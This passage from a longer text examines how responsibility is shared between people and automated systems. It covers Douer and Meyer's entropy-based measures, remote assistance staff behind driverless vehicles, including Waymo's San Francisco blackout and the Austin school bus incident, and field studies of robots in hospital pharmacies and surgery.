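Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and machine finally carry out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once we know the machine's measurements, analysis and selected action. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the human. The share is 0 if the machine's information fully determines the final action, and 1 if it doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

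Suppose a robot's software recommends "send" or "hold" for each delivery and a pharmacist makes the decision. Each outcome occurs half the time, so H(Z) is one bit. If the recommendation predicts the pharmacist's decision 90% of the time, the pharmacist's share is:

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ÷ 1 ≈ 0.47

A pharmacist who overrules the software once in ten deliveries gets nearly half the causal responsibility. This share is larger than one in ten because entropy measures how unpredictable the decisions are, not how many of them differ from the recommendation. If the recommendation predicts the decision 99% of the time, the share falls to about 0.08.

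A pharmacist who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every delivery would get a share of 1. One who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would get 0, because the recommendation would still predict every decision. The share indicates whether something other than the machine is influencing the result, but not whether that influence is good judgement or noise.

### When the machine is better than the person

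Douer and Meyer tried the model on a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a human decides whether to fire. They assumed an ideal operator who knows exactly how reliable the machine is and optimally combines its classification with their own observations.

The human's share of responsibility depends heavily on how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets, an ability commonly measured as sensitivity. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, the human share drops below 20%, and when it is more than three times the human's, the share is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, the human share is roughly 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, because the human has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

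Differences in priorities can raise the operator's share again, because the operator has good reason to disregard advice based on someone else's priorities. If the machine's designers worry most about missing a target and the operator worries most about hitting a civilian, the operator's share can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, even with a machine three times as sensitive.

Douer and Meyer also calculate that the human share can be the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. This seems to contradict the distinction between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where silence counts as consent only at level 6, but the model leaves out time. Approval and veto may well be equivalent when the operator has an hour to decide, but the driving experiments suggest that they differ when the operator has three seconds.

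Douer and Meyer argue from these calculations that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They hold that meaningful human control requires some causal influence. Even a large share of that influence would not be enough under Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's definition, since the coin-tossing pharmacist has the largest share possible but does not respond to reasons.

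### An almost perfect alarm in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor indicates that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and indicates that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. Flushing the tank then ruins the milk. An operator who doubts the sensor can walk to the tank, climb a ladder and look inside, but this takes about 15 minutes.

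Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators thought that they could judge for themselves whether a tank was empty about nine times out of ten. If an alert comes in and the operator believes that the tank still has milk in it, the tank is nevertheless 99.775% likely to be empty. Flushing a tank that contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless inspection costs 750. The expected costs are therefore:

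- flush at once: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels
- inspect first: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

An operator who wants to keep average costs down should obey every alert. The alert then leaves no uncertainty about the action, so the operator's computed share of responsibility is zero.

The researchers asked five employees to judge three imagined incidents. In one, the operator trusted an alert and flushed a tank that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, and the factory lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought the person at the controls had little responsibility for the loss, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker assigned full or nearly full responsibility. In another incident, the operator distrusted an alert, inspected the tank and found it empty. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production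 worker still held the operator responsible for the delay, so operators could apparently be blamed whether or not they trusted the alert.

Douer and colleagues call these five opinions anecdotal. They compare the pattern to the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. They say their earlier laboratory study found something similar, but the participants in that study rated another person's responsibility much as they rated their own.

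The managers' verdict on the ruined milk was also more reasonable than the zero suggests. A full tank lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is much more suspicious than an average one. The figure of one in 4,000 doesn't account for this. The supervisor who had filled the tank was away from the control room, and complained that the operator could have called to ask. Displaying each tank's last filling time next to the alert would have given the operator something to contribute.

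### When people overrule a better machine

The zero in the dairy applies to an ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments at Tel Aviv University on what people do in practice. Students acted as quality inspectors and judged whether a rectangle was an intact item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be longer, but the two groups overlapped in length, so nobody could be sure. A red or green light showed a computer's classification of the same item.

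The first experiment had 60 participants. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart and half saw easier ones. Everyone worked with a weak aid, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. They made 100 decisions with each, the first 50 for practice. Participants lost two points for letting a defective item through and one for rejecting an intact one.

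A second experiment, with 30 participants, used only the harder rectangles and the strong aid. It compared the aid's ordinary setting with one that almost never missed a defect but raised many false alarms. The table shows the human share that the model predicted and the share that the researchers measured.

| Person's own ability | Computer aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
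| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Weak | Strong (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| Weak | Strong, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, so the model puts the conditions in nearly the right order, but the size of the share can still be far off. People with weak ability and a strong aid had more than three times the model's recommended level of influence.

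Their extra influence made the results worse. In the first experiment, these participants and the aid together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability compared with the computer's. Bainbridge mentions an older study in which computer help also reduced performance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

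Participants judged their own contribution fairly accurately. But their ratings depended mostly on how good they thought the aid was, and less on how much they had influenced the decisions. People who supervise a machine they think is good might therefore feel less responsible than they are.

The experiments leave out the main problems that Bainbridge described. Forty per cent of the items were defective, participants saw on screen straight away whether they were right, and the session was short enough to avoid fatigue. A pharmacist who supervises a robot may wait weeks for a serious fault and never learn whether an intervention was necessary.

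### A small share can go with a serious duty

A share of 0.08 measures a person's causal influence, not their portion of the blame. Suppose a hospital installs a bedside scanner and the nurses almost always follow it. Their average share in accepting or rejecting a bag becomes very small, but if a patient says that the bag looks different from yesterday's, the nurse still has a duty to stop and check. Douer and Meyer also separate a person's assigned duties from their causal influence, and they measure only the influence. They worry that an organisation may hold people answerable for results they could hardly affect. A low share is a good reason to look for this problem, but it doesn't show whether the hospital should remove the duty or give the nurse better means of fulfilling it.

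Rare interventions are a more serious problem. If the pharmacist in the earlier example overrules the software once in a thousand deliveries, the share is only about 0.01, even though that intervention may prevent a fatal dose. The formula gives preventing a death no more weight than preventing an unnecessary trip to the linen cupboard, because the stakes affect the share only by influencing when people overrule the machine. An analyst could calculate a separate share for emergencies, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable figure.

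Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, look at what each party should have known. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person to review. After an error, an investigator asks whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake. If so, and the AI had flagged the case, the responsibility falls on the human reviewer. Otherwise, it falls on the AI and on whoever designed the rule for flagging cases.

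This brings in the designer, who is easy to overlook when calculating the operator's share of responsibility. If a robot is confidently wrong and never calls the technician, the designer would be responsible, not the technician. A person or organisation would also have to take on any responsibility assigned to the AI, because a machine cannot hold consequential responsibility. However, the rule for flagged cases seems harsh if it means blaming a reviewer who did as well as any person could.

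### Judging one past decision

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) addresses the complaint about averages by measuring single events separately. It offers two measures for a case in which the person made the final choice. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person's own observations. The other rates how reasonable the decision was, given everything the person knew at the time.

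In one example, an alarm warns of something that is present in one case out of five. The operator should estimate a 72% chance that it is present based on the alarm alone, but only 1% based on their own observation. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so the operator ignores the alarm. The alarm turns out to have been correct.

To find the operator's contribution, Douer and Meyer compare the combined estimate with the estimate from each source. They use a standard measure of distance between probabilities, which is 0 when two estimates are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the alarm's and 0.16 from the operator's, so the operator's share of the information is:

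0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.16) ≈ 79%

To judge the choice itself, they give each correct decision 10 points, a false alarm −10 and a miss −20. Ignoring the alarm was worth 7.6 points on average and obeying it −8.4. The operator therefore gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, despite the bad outcome. This is a fairer result than the verdicts in the dairy, where people knew the outcome.

The reasonableness score has the technical weakness of changing with the unit of measurement, because it compares exponentials of the expected points. In one of Douer and Meyer's close cases, the slightly worse option scores 78%. If we multiplied all the points by ten, which only changes the unit, the same choice would score about 9%. An investigator can rely on the score to identify the better option, but should be wary of reading much into the percentage.

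Both measures also require someone to work out what the operator saw and how much each kind of mistake mattered. In a hospital, the nurse and the finance department might well disagree about how serious a given mistake is.

### Giving the supervisor something to work with

Most of Bainbridge's remedies either keep people in practice or avoid depending on them. If stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should shut itself down. A delivery robot in a corridor can do this, but an aircraft in flight cannot. If a failure develops within seconds, the response also has to be automatic. Bainbridge thought nobody should build a plant where such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

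For slower failures, operators could control the process by hand for a short time on every shift, or practise on a simulator. Training should include general strategies for solving problems, because operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults. The hospital could have pharmacists practise recalling a robot and arranging a porter once a month, so that they are not doing it for the first time in an emergency. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, since its operators get the least experience from their ordinary work.

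A person who has to check a machine's decisions must be able to follow them. Bainbridge accepted that this might require the computer to work more slowly or use a less efficient method. Douer and Meyer add that people make a real difference only when they have information or abilities that the machine lacks. For the delivery robot, this might mean showing the pharmacist which wards are waiting for urgent drugs, if the routing software does not have that information. If a hospital can find nothing like this for the pharmacist to add, it would be more honest to run the robot without a nominal supervisor or to stop using it for medicines.

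## Remote staff behind driverless vehicles and other robots

Someone who cannot usefully watch a machine for hours may still be able to answer a question about a situation it encounters. Most driverless vehicle companies organise their remote work around this idea. When a vehicle cannot interpret a situation, it sends a request to a remote centre, a staff member responds, and the vehicle continues. This arrangement suits a single vehicle with an unusual problem. It failed in San Francisco in December 2025, when many vehicles sent requests at once, and in Austin, Texas, about three weeks later, when a person gave the wrong answer.

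### Who controls the movement

In remote monitoring, a person watches vehicles from a distance without affecting how they move. In remote assistance, the person gives advice or approval, but the robot still controls its own movement. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

Driverless vehicle companies care a great deal about the difference between assisting a vehicle and driving it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that remote staff at Aurora, a driverless truck company, can only make suggestions, which the truck follows only if it can find a safe way to do so.

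Companies also differ on monitoring. Zoox's remote staff watch its fleet and give advice on request, while Waymo's staff see a vehicle only after it sends a request. A Zoox employee could therefore have a duty to notice a stranded robotaxi that has not called for help, but it would be unfair to expect this of a Waymo agent.

Some tools come close to remote driving. Waymo has one for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and, as of February 2026, had never used it outside training.

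Remote assistance can still have a large effect on the result. The technician in the misdelivery case never drove the hospital robot, but the antibiotic went to the wrong ward because of the stops the technician chose.

### From the vehicle's question to its action

Motional, which runs its remote centre in Las Vegas, gives the example of a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. In Motional's letter, the process runs roughly as follows:

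1. The car detects that the situation is unusual and stops safely.
2. It sends the centre a request with details of the scene and a proposed plan.
3. An agent looks at the car's outside camera and sensor data, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blockage.
4. The car checks its surroundings again and carries out the plan only if it can do so safely. If something is in the way, it stays where it is.
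5. If remote advice does not solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

This resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts once a person approves, except that the car can still drop the plan after approval.

Waymo's software sends each request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A Waymo video shows a car delaying taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

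Remote staff also do some of what a driver would do after a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old who had run into the road. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

### What seven companies told a senator

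In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent seven companies questions about remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) presents the findings. The report comes from a critic of the practice, and on the day of its release Markey's office also announced plans for a law to restrict the practice and asked NHTSA to investigate. But the office also published the companies' letters, so readers can check most of its claims.

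| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Location of remote staff | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140, or 500 at worst | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 to the car | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas and California | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, by its own definition |
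| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States | No |

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a count of requests would not be very informative, because its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair point about the raw count, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan, and the two figures together would have been informative. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages show the mix of requests, not how many there were.

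Markey's office has a weaker case about delays. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An agent takes seconds to read a request and respond, so an extra tenth of a second from the Philippines probably matters little. Delay matters more when the remote worker is driving, because a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla, the one company that allows remote driving at this speed, gave no figure for its delays.

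According to Tesla's letter, its operators can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and only after everything else has failed. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for field staff or the emergency services, which could be very useful to a firefighter whose way is blocked. Because the operator temporarily controls the car, an investigator would need to know exactly when control passed between the car and the operator.

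Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of its agents work in the Philippines. Those agents hold Philippine driving licences and receive training in American road rules, while staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex cases. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence does not test knowledge of American roads. The objection has some force, although a licence is only a rough test of whether someone can interpret a camera image.

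Working conditions vary too. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while those at May Mobility work shifts of less than eight hours and take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Attention fades quickly in people who wait for rare signals, so these differences may deserve as much scrutiny as the delays.

The companies' main defence is that the vehicle remains the driver and can reject bad advice. Markey's office attributes this assurance to all seven companies, but only six give it, in slightly different forms. May Mobility, for instance, says its vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Tesla's letter instead describes limits on speed, acceleration and connection quality.

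### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waited at junctions for an answer, and the company eventually suspended its service.

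According to the Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, but just over 800 of its robotaxis entered the affected area, so some cars stopped more than once. Several accounts say that more than 1,500 vehicles stalled, which seems to be a misreading of the number of stoppages. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes.

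On an ordinary day, cars send requests for mostly unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a badly parked van, so a small group of agents can serve a large fleet. A power cut causes hundreds of cars to send requests at the same time.

Waiting times can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 agents are free and each needs 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, most cars get an answer promptly. If the rate doubles to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute even with every agent working at full speed. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes.

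In Sommerville's terms, the agents' responsibility was overloaded. Detecting this requires adding up the requests that a whole fleet could make in the same hour. A responsibility diagram for one car would not have revealed the overload, because it would have shown a single request and an agent able to answer it.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering their requests in the order they arrive would not help much, because the car at the front of a jam has to move before the ones behind it can. Smith offered this as speculation, and Waymo has not published enough about its queue to show whether he is right.

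Smith also asks what a vehicle should do while it waits for a remote agent to respond. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. A car that stops in a live traffic lane may avoid a collision but still endanger other road users. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses where a human driver would not is arguably a Level 3 system, even if the company calls it Level 4. On this view, the remote agent is part of the fallback as well as an adviser.

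Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate completely, because managers decided how many agents to employ but software determined when a car would request one. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and had to adapt them to its current scale. The precaution had become risky as the fleet grew from a few dozen cars to hundreds.

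### How the work reached firefighters

The backlog of requests for remote assistance soon led to delays on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. City staff called the hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor contacted the company's executives directly and got through almost at once.

SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo had earlier told state regulators that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Both accounts can be accurate, since even a few obstructions can cause long delays.

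People also had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo's figures suggest that it did most of this work itself. The company told KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that its own crews or tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that emergency crews had moved cars in two instances. City officials complained that their crews had become "default roadside assistance", but the larger burden on the city was probably the time staff spent on hold and the routes crews could not use.

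Firefighters could ask Waymo to have a remote agent move a car, but sometimes they could not reach the company or the agent could not get the car to move. They then had to move it themselves, without the means to do so easily. The job fell to them because they were nearest, though no one had decided that it was a good use of a fire crew.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described several changes. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars that receive this information don't need to ask remote staff about dark signals. Preventing many of these requests will probably work better than hiring enough agents for the busiest evening of the year. But this only covers power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood could leave every car needing help with a different problem. Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would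 have more capacity.

As a more general safeguard, Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. That would have spared the dispatcher 53 minutes on hold, but the person who answers still needs a way to get the car moving.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

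Shortly before eight in the morning, a Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching a school bus on the opposite side of a street in Austin. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so Texas law required other traffic to stop and wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident.

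The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the car followed. There was no crash.

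Human drivers made the same mistake as the agent or ignored the bus. But the car had correctly stopped for children, and it began moving again because it relied on mistaken information from a person who was there to make it safer.

The question asked about two things at once, so "No" would have been correct if the vehicle was not a school bus or if it was a school bus with its signals off. The reply alone does not show which the agent meant. The NTSB has not said what the agent saw, why the agent answered "No", or whether the screen offered an option such as "can't tell", so it is too early to say that the wording caused the error.

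But the wording divided the decision awkwardly. The agent supplied a fact about the bus and the software worked out what to do with it, so nobody had to consider directly whether the car should drive past children who were boarding. The table compares the actual question with three invented alternatives.

| Question | What the agent decides | What a wrong answer could mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this a school bus with active signals?" | Two facts together | The car passes the bus, though the agent never approved that |
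| "Is a stop arm extended?" | One fact | The car passes the bus, but an investigator can see which fact was wrong |
| "Should the car pass this bus now?" | The manoeuvre | The car passes the bus with the agent's explicit approval |
| "The car will wait for the bus to leave. Is there a reason not to wait?" | Whether to depart from the safe choice | A wrong "no" only keeps the car waiting |

The last version seems best for a school bus, because a car that waits unnecessarily holds up traffic for a minute or so, while one that moves too early could kill a child. Waymo could also have required a second agent to agree before the car moved. Extra checks add to the queue, as happened in San Francisco, so a company has to reserve them for questions where a mistake would be serious.

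The case also shows a limit to the companies' assurance that a vehicle can reject bad advice. A car can check a suggested path for cyclists and other obstacles because its sensors detect them independently of the agent. Checking an answer about something the car could not interpret itself is much harder. If the lane past the bus was clear, as it may have been, a search for obstacles would have found no reason to stay. To reject the answer, the car would have had to give more weight to its own reading of the stop arms than to the agent's, but it had requested help because it needed confirmation.

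Markey's office also uses the Austin case to cast doubt on this assurance, and asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a slightly old picture should have shown much the same scene.

### What investigators have found since

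Other Waymo cars also passed stopped school buses, but remote staff may have had no part in most of those cases. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect, in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its signals. The Austin school district had already asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it fixed the problem. Waymo refused, according to Shepardson (2026) in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

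The incidents continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB added one from 25 March to its investigation. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) adds that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished the update.

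As of early December 2026, the NTSB does not seem to have published a probable cause for the January incident. This is not unusual, since Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. The report would be most useful if it included the agent's view of the bus, which would help show whether the agent could have given a better answer if asked a better question.

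### Robots in homes and shops

Some companies that sell robots for homes and shops rely on remote workers to control the robots' movements directly. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid home robot NEO in October 2025, it offered to have its own staff operate the robot remotely for chores NEO had not yet learned. Owners would book these sessions and could put parts of the home off limits. In Japan, Telexistence has used robots to restock drinks in convenience stores. Workers in the Philippines monitor the robots and take control when one fails, for example by dropping a bottle.

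In the terms used for vehicles, the shop workers do both monitoring and remote driving, while NEO's operators do remote driving by appointment. If NEO breaks a plate during a booked session, an investigator should start with the operator, as with the laboratory robot Dra. The owner agreed to the session but did not control the arm. The owner needs to know when a session begins and ends, because a robot looks much the same whether software or a person is moving it.

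Homes also make it harder to limit what remote staff can see. Motional gives its agents no access to cameras or microphones inside the car, because they need only a view of the road. Someone who loads a dishwasher through a remote-controlled robot has to see the kitchen, and perhaps whoever is in it.

Stopping can be unsafe when a robot loses its connection to the operator. A shop robot can usually leave a bottle on the shelf and wait, but a home robot might be holding a pan of hot water. The maker therefore has to decide in advance what the robot will do if the connection fails halfway through a task, and which tasks nobody should attempt remotely.

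## How robots change who does what in hospitals and other workplaces

Staff at a remote centre are employed to help robots, but in most workplaces the people who keep a robot going have some other job, and much of the help they give appears in no job description. Researchers can find it by watching people work, sometimes for a year or more. In these field studies, they have recorded reconfiguration, a change in the arrangement of people and machines, and in the responsibilities that go with it, after a system is in use. Several of the most detailed studies come from hospitals, where people in occupations of very unequal status share machines.

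### One robot on two wards

*Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study of how staff at one hospital responded to a delivery robot that they loaded and that drove itself. The researchers found "dramatic differences" between a medical ward and a post-partum ward, which cares for women who have just given birth.

The wards differed mainly in the work around the robot. According to a summary of the study by Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, staff on the post-partum ward faced fewer emergencies and had fewer things to do at once. A maintenance worker there did not have to transport patients and was always available to load linen. The team regarded the robot as a useful and necessary colleague. On the medical ward, people had to divide their attention between the robot and patients.

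A function allocation for the whole hospital would have assigned driving to the robot and loading to a person on both wards. It would not have shown that staff on the medical ward effectively had no time for this new duty, since the person who was supposed to load the robot might be moving a patient when it arrived.

The study prompted two kinds of advice. *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2010) emphasises that robots that speak and move around freely need suitable "social behaviors". Boinot recommends fitting the robot to the working culture of each unit. Better social behaviors might make the robot's interruptions less annoying, but someone would still have to load it, so a hospital should probably start with Boinot's advice.

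The fit between robot and task seems to matter outside hospitals too. For *Working with a Service Robot*, Turunen, Tuunainen and Liu interviewed 22 employees of a Finnish hotel that had tried out a room-service robot called Kalle. They link the robot's effect on performance to how well it suited the task.

In nursing, Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots currently suit auxiliary and background roles best. Wider use in patient care would require continued organisational support, robots that fit clinical routines, and solutions to problems of coordination and accountability. Carrying linen is a background role to patients, but it may not feel that way to staff who have to stop what they are doing to load the robot.

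### A dispensing robot in two pharmacies

In *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations*, Barrett and colleagues (2011) studied robots in two British hospital pharmacies, which they call Duke and Princess. They spent 20 days observing the pharmacies and carried out 41 formal interviews. Duke installed its robot in spring 2004 and Princess in October 2005. Each robot was a large, stationary cupboard that held around 10,000 items. A mechanical arm inside fetched boxes by their barcodes and sent them down chutes to the front of the pharmacy.

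Three occupations had previously shared the work at the shelves. Pharmacists, who had at least four years of university education, screened the prescriptions. Technicians, who had at least two years of college training, did most of the labelling and picked the medicines, which staff called "shopping". Assistants, who needed no prior training, restocked the shelves and collected supplies for the wards, with little supervision and no need to coordinate with one another.

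The chief pharmacist argued that a robot would reduce errors and improve productivity, which was also government policy. Pharmacists hoped to spend more time on research and with patients, and technicians wanted new skills. Members of both groups visited the manufacturer and requested changes, including a screen that showed whether an item was in stock. Nobody involved the assistants in the planning, although they would load the machine.

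Loading soon became a problem because the arm could handle only one item at a time. The software put medicines for waiting patients first, then ward supplies, and loading last. Assistants had to wait to load, especially around noon, when the clinics sent many patients. Princess asked one assistant to start at seven instead of nine so that she could load the robot while it was idle. The chief technician also had some stock moved back to ordinary shelves, so assistants had to keep track of two locations. Assistants sometimes missed breaks or worked late.

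The technicians were waiting too. When an assistant ordered 40 packs of eye ointment for a clinic, the arm was busy for several minutes while patients' orders queued up. A pharmacist and the chief technician then changed the software to reject any order for more than nine of the same item. The change sped up work at the front by the next day, but assistants had to collect the larger orders by hand.

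Assistants also depended on technicians to clear jams, because they did not have the necessary password. On the day a researcher was watching, one assistant had already fetched a technician five times, and said the latest repair had taken five seconds. The assistant had to load the robot but could not restart it, which is an example of Sommerville's problem of a duty without the matching authority. A short training course could probably have dealt with any safety concerns about letting assistants reach into a cupboard with a moving arm.

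The assistants eventually got a longer feed belt, which let them scan up to 60 items and leave the robot to store them later. But the belt introduced a new kind of error, in which the robot sometimes delivered the wrong medicine. Pharmacists and technicians assumed a person was at fault, so they watched the assistants load. A pharmacy manager realised from watching that features of the system made accurate loading harder than it looked. Nobody had solved the problem by the end of the fieldwork, and the assistants, who had once worked largely unobserved, were now closely supervised.

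| Group | What they hoped for | Change in duties | Change in authority and recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | More time for research and patients | Less dispensing, more clinical work | Kept control of the pharmacy and gained standing in the hospital |
| Technicians | New skills and higher status | Less picking, more repairs and reprogramming | Gained control of the robot and recognition as its experts |
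| Assistants | Little, since nobody had consulted them | Slower loading, two sets of stock, large orders by hand | Lost control over their own pace and came under closer supervision |

The robot mostly did what the hospital had bought it to do, making dispensing more efficient and lowering the overall error rate. The project would have counted as a success on those two targets, but they did not measure how it affected the assistants.

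Barrett and colleagues don't think managers set out to downgrade the assistants' work. They describe the relationship between pharmacists and assistants as one of neglect, and a pharmacy manager admitted that "we forgot about them". This is believable, but the assistants were easier to forget because they were not at the meetings. Technicians could raise delays that affected them with the pharmacist who administered the system, while assistants mostly had to change their own routines.

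The researchers suggest that things might have gone differently if assistants had attended the meetings or received training on the software. That seems likely, though nobody tried it. The similar results at the second pharmacy are weaker evidence than they seem, because both pharmacies had the same chief pharmacist, shared some staff and could copy each other's software changes.

### Surgeons who learn by watching

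The pharmacy robot took over a task from people. In robotic surgery, people still do most of the work, but it has moved from trainees to senior surgeons. Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) combines a two-year study of open and robotic surgery at five sites with interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) compares two prostate operations. In the open operation, a resident (a surgeon in training) does much of the work beside a senior surgeon, and both have their hands in the patient. Six months later, the same resident attends a robotic operation. The senior surgeon controls the robot's arms from a console 15 feet from the patient and can do the whole procedure alone. The operation takes four hours, and the resident will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes. If she makes a mistake, the senior surgeon can take back control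 by tapping a touch screen.

Beane estimated that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice", according to UC Santa Barbara, where he worked. The university also reports that American surgeons performed more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, up 73% from 2012.

Open surgery needed a second pair of hands, which gave the resident a reason to take part. The robot removed that need, and residents lost training as a result. A list that divides tasks between people and machines would not show this loss, because the surgeon still decides where to cut and the robot's arms follow. Robots were expected to offer greater precision and a more comfortable working position, and nobody seems to have intended them to reduce training. Teaching hospitals added robotic technique to the curriculum without allowing enough time to learn both methods thoroughly.

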